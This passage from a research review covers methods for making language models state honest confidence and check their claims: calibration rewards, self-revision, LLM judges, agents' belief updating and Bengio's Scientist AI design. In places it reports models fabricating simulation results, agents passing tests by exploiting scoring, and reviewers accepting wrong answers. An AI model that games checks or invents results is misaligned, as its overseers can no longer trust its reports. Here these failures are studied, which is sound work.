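| Unfamiliar datasets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar datasets: ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar datasets: Brier score | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar datasets: telling right from wrong | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness had an ECE and Brier score equal to its error rate, as a model would if it stated 100 percent confidence every time. It was wrong on 37 percent of the HotpotQA questions, and both scores were 0.37. On the unfamiliar datasets, its error rate was 46 percent and both scores were 0.46.

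This near-constant certainty explains why correctness-only training lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on the unfamiliar datasets. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 percentage points, which brought it closer to the high stated confidence. On the other datasets, confidence rose but accuracy hardly changed. A developer who measured calibration only on the training task would conclude that the training had improved calibration.

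On the version of HotpotQA used for training, RLCR also had a lower ECE than correctness-only training (0.08 compared with 0.54). When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, RLCR reduced the ECE on mathematics tests from 0.26 to 0.10. The size of the reduction varied with other models. On HotpotQA, the ECE was 0.09 instead of 0.38 for OLMo-2 7B, but 0.23 instead of 0.36 for Qwen3-8B.

RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to discuss its uncertainty, but the reward matters more. Giving the same prompt to the correctness-only model reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. An RLCR model that skipped the discussion had an ECE of 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

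Developers can also train a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right, without changing the original model. On HotpotQA, this reduced the ECE of the correctness-only model's answers to 0.07. The second model was worse than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones on the unfamiliar datasets (0.58 against 0.68), but better on mathematics (0.78 against 0.67). Running a second model of the same size takes a lot of extra compute, but these results suggest that a good part of RLCR's benefit comes from training on checked answers, regardless of which network is trained.

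This kind of training teaches a model to predict whether its answer will pass the check. That is the same as predicting whether the answer is true only if the check is reliable. For example, one test question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas without including a paragraph that stated it. The correctness-only model answered that he was American. The RLCR model used his appearances in French and Italian films to answer "French", with a stated confidence of 0.4. The answer key was "Lithuanian-born French", and the grader required an exact match, so "French" counted as wrong.

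### The cost in accuracy

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics. Ma and colleagues found a larger drop when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. RLCR averaged 56.5 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 60.4 percent for correctness-only training.

Most of that difference seems to come from asking the model to state its confidence at all. When the correctness-only model also had to do this, its average accuracy was 57.4 percent, only 0.9 points above RLCR's. RLCR was more accurate than this model on three of the five benchmarks and less accurate on the other two, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the larger of the two gaps, 32.8 percent for RLCR against 40.0, amounts to about two problems.

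But other evidence suggests that RLCR reduces accuracy. On three programming benchmarks, RLCR averaged 48.2 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for correctness-only training. RLCR also scored lower on all five mathematics benchmarks with both of the other models that Ma and colleagues tried. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, RLCR's reward lowered Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy by at most about 2 points, and on some questions not at all. RLCR therefore probably reduces accuracy slightly, though not necessarily by as much as the headline comparison suggests.

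Ma and colleagues offer a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right. To lower the model's average confidence, training has to make the confident responses less likely, but making them more likely is what raises accuracy. In the proof, the updates for accuracy and calibration therefore point in opposing directions, and the conflict is stronger the more closely confidence follows correctness.

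The proof derives its calibration update by treating accuracy as fixed, but the update can change accuracy. Suppose a model gives two responses to a question equally often, a right one with 90 percent confidence and a wrong one with 70 percent. Its accuracy is 50 percent and its average confidence is 80 percent, a gap of 30 points. The update makes the wrong response more common, because that lowers average confidence. If the wrong response reaches 60 percent, average confidence falls to 78 percent, but accuracy falls to 40 percent and the gap widens to 38 points. If the right response reached 60 percent instead, the gap would narrow to 22 points.

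More generally, when probability shifts from wrong responses to right ones, accuracy rises at least as fast as average confidence, so an overconfident model becomes better calibrated. RLCR's Brier loss also favors the right response in the example, since the loss is 0.01 for that response and 0.49 for the wrong one. The proof therefore doesn't explain why RLCR would lower accuracy.

A more likely explanation is that RLCR gives one reward to the whole response. Suppose every response to a question gives the right answer. Training on correctness alone would change nothing, but RLCR gives a reward of 1 to a response that states 100 percent confidence and 0.96 to one that states 80 percent. The update reinforces all the reasoning in the more confident response, even if the other response's reasoning was more careful. This adds noise to what the model learns about solving problems. Ma and colleagues'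 measurements fit this account, since the size of the updates fluctuated more under RLCR than under their own method.

### Training the answer and the number separately

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), avoids this mixing. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for the tokens before the marker depends only on whether the answer is right, and the reward for the tokens after it depends only on how close the stated confidence is to a target.

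The target is a weighted average of the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among all eight to the same question. If six of the eight are right, the share is 0.75, and with equal weights the target is (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875 for a right answer and (0.75 + 0) / 2 = 0.375 for a wrong one. The share is a steadier signal than a single result, while the model learns from the individual result to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

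Averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks, the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 after DCPO, only slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. DCPO improved more on RLCR in accuracy, reaching 60.8 percent, about the same as correctness-only training without stated confidence. On MATH-500, the largest of the benchmarks, DCPO's confidence also distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better, scoring 0.861 against 0.782. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and the ECE rose to 0.258.

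DCPO's reward for confidence isn't a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out, because it uses the absolute difference between the stated number and the target. In the example with six right answers out of eight, suppose the model can't tell which of its answers are right. If it stated its true chance of being right, 0.75, its average penalty would be 0.1875, but if it stated 0.875, the penalty would be only 0.125. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to correct confidence, but they assume a strictly proper rule, so the theorem doesn't apply to the reward they use. The good measured calibration is evidence that DCPO works on these benchmarks, but DCPO lacks the guarantee that RLCR has.

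Separate training can also produce a less useful kind of calibration. Damani and colleagues started from a model already trained only for correctness and applied the Brier score only to its discussion of uncertainty and its stated confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent and the ECE was a respectable 0.08, but the model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.53 compared with RLCR's 0.69. They suggest that such a model may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other. DCPO trains the two at the same time, which may be why it didn't have this problem.

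### Forecasts of real events

A model can also learn by forecasting events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. It reads a question such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, states a probability, and receives a score once the answer is known. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues apply this approach in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025).

For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score needs no added reward for correctness. The question is fixed and the model gives only a probability, so it can't score well by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0 percent confidence in it. If the model gives an event a 0 percent chance and the event happens, it loses a full point. This assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event.

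Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers can train on past events. They then have to make sure that the outcomes aren't in the model's pretraining data and that the model can't find them through a search. Otherwise the model earns its reward by recalling or looking up the outcomes instead of predicting them, and its confidence on open questions may be far too high.

Each event also resolves only once, and an event with a 70 percent chance may or may not happen, whereas a mathematics problem has the same correct answer however often the model attempts it. This makes it harmful to divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the usual training algorithm does.

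Suppose the model writes two forecasts for such an event, 60 and 80 percent. Both are 10 points from the true probability of 70 percent, so training should favor neither. If the event happens, the Brier loss is 0.16 for the lower forecast and 0.04 for the higher one. If it doesn't, the losses are 0.36 and 0.64. The higher forecast does better by 0.12 in the first case and worse by 0.28 in the second. Weighted by the 70 and 30 percent chances of the two cases, these differences average to zero.

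Dividing by the standard deviation turns every such difference into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse one. The higher forecast then gets +1 70 percent of the time and −1 the other 30 percent, for an average of +0.4. Training therefore keeps pushing the forecast toward 100 percent, even though the scoring rule is proper. Bereket and Leskovec report this kind of overconfidence in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). Turtel and colleagues leave out the division, and Damani and colleagues followed them in RLCR.

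Checking whether a model's stated confidence matches outcomes takes many events. Even if its 70 percent forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the share that come true in a sample of 100 independent forecasts will typically differ from 70 percent by about 5 percentage points. The uncertainty is greater when outcomes depend on each other, as with many questions about the same election.

Rewarding a model for good forecasts also doesn't guarantee that it states everything it has learned. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* suggests this, since it describes a probe that was better calibrated than the model's stated forecasts.

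### Calibration without knowledge

A weather forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days is perfectly calibrated, like the earlier model that stated 60 percent every time. A second forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, says 70 percent on a third of the days and 10 percent on the rest, but only this one can tell which days are more likely to have rain.

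The Brier score separates the two. If we group forecasts by the stated number, the average score is

calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event occurred in that group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency. Base uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency. Both forecasters have a calibration error of 0 and a base uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The first has a discrimination of 0 and scores 0.21. The second has a discrimination of 1/3 × 0.4² + 2/3 × 0.2² = 0.08 and gets the better (lower) score of 0.21 − 0.08 = 0.13.

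The same comparison shows how much RLCR's confidence reveals about individual answers. A model that is right with frequency b would get a Brier score of b(1 − b) by stating b every time. The table compares this score with the one RLCR achieved after training on HotpotQA.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Brier score from always stating the accuracy | RLCR's Brier score | Telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
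| HotpotQA, training version | 44.4% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA, standard version | 62.1% | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

RLCR clearly beats the constant number on both versions of HotpotQA, especially the one with missing paragraphs, where the input gives more clues to whether an answer is correct. Among the six unfamiliar datasets, it clearly beats the constant only on TriviaQA. The constant is hard to beat because setting it requires knowing the model's accuracy on each dataset in advance. Still, the comparison shows that an ECE of 0.03 on the training task is little guide to how far to trust the model's stated confidence on other datasets.

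On CommonsenseQA, ECE alone would favor the wrong model. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09, and RLCR had 0.30. But the correctness-only model stated nearly full confidence in every answer, and it looked well calibrated because the questions were easy enough for it to get 91 percent right. Its confidence scored exactly 0.50, or chance level, at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's stated confidence helped identify which answers were wrong, although it was mostly too low.

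RLCR's kind of error is easier to repair. With some checked answers from the new dataset, a developer could raise all of RLCR's numbers to the right level while keeping their order. This adjustment can't help when every answer has the same stated confidence. RLCR's numbers also help in choosing among several answers to the same question. When Damani and colleagues weighted the model's votes by stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than under a simple majority vote.

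## Checking beliefs against tools, tests and observations

A model trained to give honest confidence might assign its program a 60 percent chance of working, but someone has to run the program to find out whether it does.

A check on an agent's claim is external if its result would probably be different if the claim were false, and if the agent cannot set the result itself. A model that grades its own summaries fails the second condition. A model that rereads its program and writes "this looks correct" may fail the first, because it might write the same about a broken program.

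Suppose an agent is 60 percent confident that a program works, and it runs a test that accepts 95 percent of working programs and 10 percent of broken ones. If the program passes, Bayes' rule raises the agent's confidence to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.04), or about 93 percent. Suppose instead that the program is reviewed by a second copy of the model that wrote it. This copy also accepts 95 percent of working programs, but it accepts 85 percent of broken ones because it makes the same mistakes as the first copy. Its approval raises the agent's confidence only to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.34), or about 63 percent.

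A second independent test as good as the first would raise confidence to 99 percent, but asking the copy again adds no evidence if it makes the same mistakes each time. A check's value depends on how often it accepts false claims of the kind this agent makes. A reviewer can catch most of the bugs that researchers plant in a program and still miss the kind that a copy of itself would write.

### What each kind of check covers

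**Running code** shows what a program does with particular inputs. A program that sorts three test lists correctly may still crash on an empty one. If the same model wrote the program and the tests, both may contain the same error about what the task requires.

Proof checkers, such as Lean, confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. They don't confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If the assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the checker will accept a valid proof of a useless theorem. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 3 − 5 is 0, which can change the meaning of a carelessly written statement. Someone who understands the original problem still has to check that the formal version matches it.

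**Retrieving a source** can confirm that the source makes a claim, but not that the claim is true. Sources also copy each other. In the earlier restaurant example, a recipe card listing nuts raised the chance of nuts from 20 to 82 percent. A second card whose copying errors were independent of the first's would raise it to about 99 percent, while a photocopy of the first would leave it at 82.

**Measurements and experiments** test claims about the world directly, though the instrument may be faulty and the result may have several explanations. A controlled experiment rules out some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent in an unfamiliar environment forms a hypothesis when an observation doesn't match its prediction, then tests it with controlled experiments. The agent stores the resulting beliefs, linked to their evidence, outside the language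 model, whose weights never change. People can therefore inspect a belief, and the agent can reuse it in other tasks.

### Looking again without new evidence

The easiest check is to ask a model to reconsider its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on the models of the time. Each model answered a question, criticized its answer and tried again, for up to two rounds. In another version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

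| | First answer | After two rounds alone | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column doesn't show that the models could find their own mistakes. The common-sense questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 would have scored about 88 percent if it had picked at random among the options it hadn't tried whenever the process continued. It scored 89.7 percent, so most of its improvement came from the use of the answer key.

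Extra attempts can also improve accuracy without any criticism. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate the mathematics problems for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem and reached 83.0 percent accuracy. A majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2 percent.

Newer models revise their answers more successfully, especially when an answer is easy to verify. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models satisfiability puzzles, which ask for true and false values that make a logical formula true. The values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. A second attempt raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 78.6 to 92.7 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100 percent. On average, it removed about two thirds of the errors. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one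 on more than 2.1 percent of the puzzles.

On other tasks the benefit was less reliable. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a wrong answer to a correct one 12.75 percent of the time and a correct answer to a wrong one 13.25 percent of the time. Across about 23 types of reasoning task, gains tended to be larger on those that other language models rated as easier to verify. The satisfiability results resemble those from He and colleagues' number puzzles, which were also easy to check. Stav and colleagues did not compare a second attempt with a majority vote, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

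Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, explains why a revision procedure can help one model and harm another. The change in accuracy is

(1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers repaired − accuracy × share of right answers spoiled

Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35.0 percent of its wrong answers to a set of yes-or-no reading questions and changed only 5.4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. But 89.3 percent of its answers were right to begin with, so it made 122 corrections and 159 new errors, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that started at 50 percent would gain about 15 points, and one that started at 87 percent would break even.

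Zhang compared 29 open models on three tasks. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. On the reading questions, all five tested wordings of the revision instruction lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful instructions to change an answer lowered it more.

A filter program can try to predict which answers are worth revising. With one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.0 percent on the reading questions, up from 80.8 percent for its first answers and 72.3 percent when it revised every answer. The filter learned from questions with known answers, so it brought in outside information. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the test questions were separate from those used to tune the filter.

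### When another model does the checking

Developers often have one language model review another because people are slower and more expensive. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer itself. Judges therefore overstate the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company or family. They understate the accuracy of stronger models, whose right answers they sometimes mark wrong.

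*Verification Mirage* (2026) made a more controlled comparison, using questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models, including itself, in a new conversation that didn't reveal which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis accounted for some judges being more lenient and some errors being harder to spot. Starting a new conversation therefore doesn't make a model an independent reviewer of its own work.

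Using a different kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models and found that both tended to make the same errors. Some of these apparent errors may come from the reference labels, since the human raters who supplied them sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

Combining different LLM judges could catch errors that one of them would miss. According to *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. On coding, GPT-5.4 was too strict and the other two were sometimes too lenient.

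Low overlap between two judges' errors doesn't prove that they err independently, however. If each judge independently made errors on 15 percent of items, both would be wrong on only about 8 percent of the items that at least one got wrong, so an overlap of 16 percent would be twice what chance predicts. To use a judge's verdict in Bayes' rule, a developer needs to know how often that judge accepts wrong answers from the model it is reviewing. Estimating that rate takes a sample of answers that someone has checked by other means. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60 to 65 percent of the errors made by the three best small judges it tested were acceptances of wrong answers, which is a reason to examine these acceptances separately from a judge's overall accuracy.

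### Do agents change their minds?

An external check does little good if the agent ignores it, so it matters both whether a model can update correctly on evidence and whether it does so as it works.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave the model the starting probability of each class and full details of how the experiments worked. After each result, the model had to state the new probabilities, which the researchers compared with the ones Bayes' rule gives.

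Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models tested updated poorly. After several experiments, they gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout.

A harder version had no exact formula and required simulation. The models recognized this, but without a way to run code, they sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal agent.

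In these tests, the prompt supplied all the relevant probabilities and asked for an update, but agents doing scientific work have to notice for themselves that a result bears on a belief. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 25,000 runs by agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown chemicals.

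In 68 percent of the recorded runs, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered. In 71 percent, they never updated a belief, and in only 26 percent did they revise one because a result had refuted it. They tested the same hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7 percent of runs.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The 26 percent is a share of all runs, including any in which no result contradicted the agent. Agents ignored evidence more often on tasks that only required following a procedure (82 percent) than on tasks that called for testing hypotheses (60 percent), though 60 percent is still high for tasks that depend on evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, also did the labelling, and it may have missed cases where an agent took a result into account without writing that it had.

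The type of tool also seems to affect an agent's confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a prompt that allowed tool use, and after reinforcement learning with tools. To keep the comparison fair, they looked only at questions the model got wrong in all three settings.

| Average confidence in wrong answers | No tools | Prompted to use tools | Trained to use tools |
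|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Web search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Running code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Running code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. This is probably because a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, whether or not the answer is right, while a program can crash or print an unexpected number. But the model was still 87 to 89 percent confident in wrong answers after learning to run code. Some of the drop in confidence may also come from difficulty using the tool, since merely prompting the model to use code lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4 to 48.6 percent.

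Xuan and colleagues measured average confidence but did not measure how far it fell when a tool contradicted a particular answer. Their results and those of Ríos-García and colleagues suggest that agents respond to contradiction weakly and unreliably. Reasoning models can evidently do better when asked to calculate an update.

Training can reduce the overconfidence that comes with search. Xuan and colleagues rewarded search agents for both accuracy and calibration, which cut the expected calibration error by up to 68 percent. For a stated confidence q, their preferred reward is

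1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) if the answer is right, and −β₂q² if it is wrong

A right answer earns a reward of at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the model never gains by answering wrong on purpose. But by Tan and colleagues' condition, honest confidence maximizes reward only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. If β₁ is larger, the model gets more reward by overstating its confidence.

Another approach is to make the agent write down its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which every change in a research agent's confidence must cite a specific piece of evidence. An agent that only planned its work went from hypothesis to test to result to the next hypothesis without ever stating an updated belief. With the protocol, a reader can trace each hypothesis from proposal to verdict.

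Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that changing the software around a model can repair its reasoning, because that software accounted for only 1.5 percent of the explained variation in success. But they compared two general-purpose designs, so their result is weak evidence about a protocol that requires an explicit update. The protocol's weakness is that the agent still chooses the numbers, so a record can show that confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent after an experiment without showing that the experiment justified the rise.

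### Spending scarce checks

Checks take money and time, so an agent or its developer has to choose which beliefs to test. Good's theorem applies only to free evidence. Other checks are worthwhile only if the agent can expect to gain more from acting on the result than it spends on the check.

In training, a label (the true answer to a practice question) is valuable if it changes what the model learns. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *When Self-Belief Misleads* to improve on majority-vote training. In the earlier example, the eight answers were 12 five times, 15 twice and 20 once. After the usual rescaling, majority voting gives each 12 a reward of +0.77 and each other answer −1.29. If 15 is right, each 15 should get +1.73 and each other answer −0.58.

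Wang and colleagues measure a label's value by the distance between these two sets of rewards (the square root of the summed squared differences), which is about 5.3 here. If the right answer is 12, the distance is zero and the label adds nothing. If none of the three answers is right, the correct rewards are all zero and the distance is 2.8, because the label would prevent a harmful update but couldn't show the model a better answer. So labels are most valuable where the vote is wrong but the model sometimes finds the right answer.

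Calculating this distance requires the label, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts it from the spread of the model's answers, their length and the network's activations. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the majority answers rated most reliable for training without labels, and gives less weight to those rated less reliable. A second classifier estimates the distance for the remaining questions. CARE requests labels for those with the highest estimates, up to 20 percent of all questions, and discards the rest. Each new label also helps train the classifiers.

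The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% random labels, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, 20% labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

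CARE closed 55 to 88 percent of the gap between majority votes and full labelling. Labelling randomly chosen questions was no better than labelling none, apparently because wrong majority answers to the other questions kept misleading the model. Results improved when the researchers trained only on the randomly chosen, labelled questions.

Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from leaving some unchecked answers out of training. It even beat a version that used the true distances, which nobody would know in practice, to choose which questions to label, but that version kept the majority answer for every unlabelled question. Developers who can get only a few labels should choose which unchecked answers to train on as carefully as they choose which questions to label.

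Some fields have even fewer checked examples. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on cybersecurity questions using 100 verified examples of reasoning and 3,000 questions without answers. Their method, HyTuning, teaches the model to imitate the verified reasoning and also rewards it for self-certainty. For questions with a verified example, the objective is

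w × (self-certainty objective) + (1 − w) × (imitation objective)

The weight w is larger when the model's confidence in its final answer grows as it reasons. For each step, HyTuning takes the rise in the log probability of that answer, counting any fall as zero, and averages these values over the steps. If the probability goes from 10 to 20 to 80 percent, the average is about 1.04. If it stays at 90 percent throughout, the average is zero, and the model learns only from the verified example.

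This weight depends entirely on the model's own confidence, so it isn't an external check. The scoring also ignores falls in confidence, so a model whose confidence went from 10 to 80 percent, back to 10 and up to 80 again would score twice as high as one whose confidence rose steadily from 10 to 80 over the same three steps. Experts who rated the reasoning found that low scores often pointed to poorly supported conclusions, but high scores didn't guarantee good ones.

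Combining the two objectives still worked better than using either alone. Average accuracy on three cybersecurity tests and one general test was 39.8 percent before training, 47.8 percent after imitation alone, 49.4 percent after self-certainty alone and 54.1 percent after HyTuning. With all the available verified examples, HyTuning reached 56.7 percent. Mixing the two objectives equally did worse than self-certainty alone, so the weighting mattered even though the model itself produced it.

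On a 500-question cybersecurity test, four of the 25 answers the model was most confident in were wrong. This 16 percent error rate is lower than its overall rate of about 27 percent, though 25 answers are too few for a precise estimate. A security team that skipped human review of those answers would have acted on four mistakes.

### When the check is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, with automated tests to check whether a model's solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set.

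Tests that reject correct work mainly make failures less informative. With the good test from the start of this section, a failure lowers the agent's confidence from 60 percent to about 8. If the test accepted only 60 percent of working programs, a failure would lower that confidence only to 40 percent, while a pass would still raise it to 90. An agent that didn't know about the flaw would discard many working programs, and training on such a test would teach it to avoid correct solutions.

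Passing a test is weaker evidence of success when wrong work can also pass. Capable agents sometimes pass by exploiting the way a test is scored instead of doing the task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. In June 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and a reader who saw only one of them could be badly misled about what the model can do.

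Simple software errors can also disable a check. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that looked for the word "CORRECT" in a judge's verdicts. Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program counted every wrong answer as right. For a model with only 1.5 billion parameters answering trivia questions, it reported 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and none incorrect, which meant a perfect score for the model's first answers. The researchers noticed the error because they had already read some of the model's mistakes.

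Zhang found a less obvious case, in which a model's reviewing step kept all 1,301 answers that it examined, 432 of them by default because the model hadn't given a clear verdict. The model got exactly 533 mathematics problems right both before and after the review, a result that could be mistaken for a sign of careful reviewing. A check that accepts everything gives no reason to change confidence in the answers. Running it again won't reveal the fault, just as more readings from a corrupted reward channel don't reveal the corruption. Testing the check on a few answers known to be wrong would reveal it.

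## Predictors trained to report what the evidence supports

Most of the methods described so far start with a model trained with rewards for its answers, then try to correct its confidence or check its claims. Another approach is to build a system that only estimates what is true and is not rewarded for the effects of its answers. Researchers call a machine that only answers questions an oracle. A prominent recent design is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

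### A world model and an inference machine

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model proposes theories that could explain the data, each made up of statements about causes and effects. It weights them by Bayes' rule and starts out favoring shorter ones:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

The inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

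Suppose two theories explain the results of a drug trial. The first gives the results a probability of 0.02. The second gives them 0.08 but takes two more bits to state, which divides its starting weight by four. The two theories therefore end up with equal weight. If the first implies a 10 percent chance that the drug damages the liver and the second implies 90 percent, the system reports 50 percent. A network trained in the ordinary way can settle on one of several equally good explanations, so it might report 10 percent.

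There are too many theories to list, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the average over them. It can train on examples generated by the world model, which should reduce the amount of real data it needs. For instance, the rules of Go fit on one page, but playing well takes a large network, which can learn from games generated with those rules.

### Separating what people write from what is true

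A language model learns to predict text, so it learns what people would say. In the Scientist AI design, a sentence in the data is evidence only that someone wrote it. One possible cause is that the sentence is true, and another is the writer's motives.

Suppose a waiter earns tips for saying that the soup is free of nuts, and one soup in five at his restaurant contains them. He says "no nuts" about every soup without nuts and about three quarters of the soups with them, which is 95 percent of the time. A model that imitates him will say it just as often. A system that treats his words as evidence calculates a 0.15 / 0.95, or 16 percent, chance of nuts after hearing "no nuts", only slightly below the original 20 percent.

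Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this distinction into a rule for preparing the training data. A record counts as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. Almost everything else is a "communication act", labelled with its source and date. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the system must also estimate whether X is true. Outside science and mathematics, most data are things people have said, so without this requirement the system would get little practice at judging facts in those areas.

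This works best when the truth of a claim explains the evidence better than anything else does. It works less well when many people believe a falsehood for the same reason, because the claim being true would also explain why they agree. Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations will usually fit the evidence better, since one fact can account for many people's statements. They list this among the assumptions that need testing.

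### A target that ignores consequences

Preference training rewards an answer for pleasing people, and correctness-only training rewards it for passing a check. Scientist AI's training penalizes any difference between the system's probabilities and those Bayes' rule gives for a fixed set of data, so only one set of answers has a penalty of zero.

Training must treat two versions of the system alike if they explain the data equally well, even if one would calm a bank's customers and the other would alarm them. Bengio and colleagues call this requirement consequence invariance. It also prevents developers from keeping the version that users like best, or the one whose forecasts did best after release. Developers can add later outcomes to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. This rule is demanding for companies, which usually learn which version to sell by watching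 how customers respond.

The system may still predict the consequences of releasing an answer. A separate program, called the scaffold, decides what to release. It uses a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of some specified harm too much.

### Plans and results

Much of this is still a plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites experiments in which neural networks learned to generate causal theories roughly in proportion to their probability given the data. Those theories were short and covered a single field, and the networks were much smaller than the leading language models. Bengio and his colleagues planned to fine-tune existing language models as guardrails first and train a full Scientist AI from scratch later.

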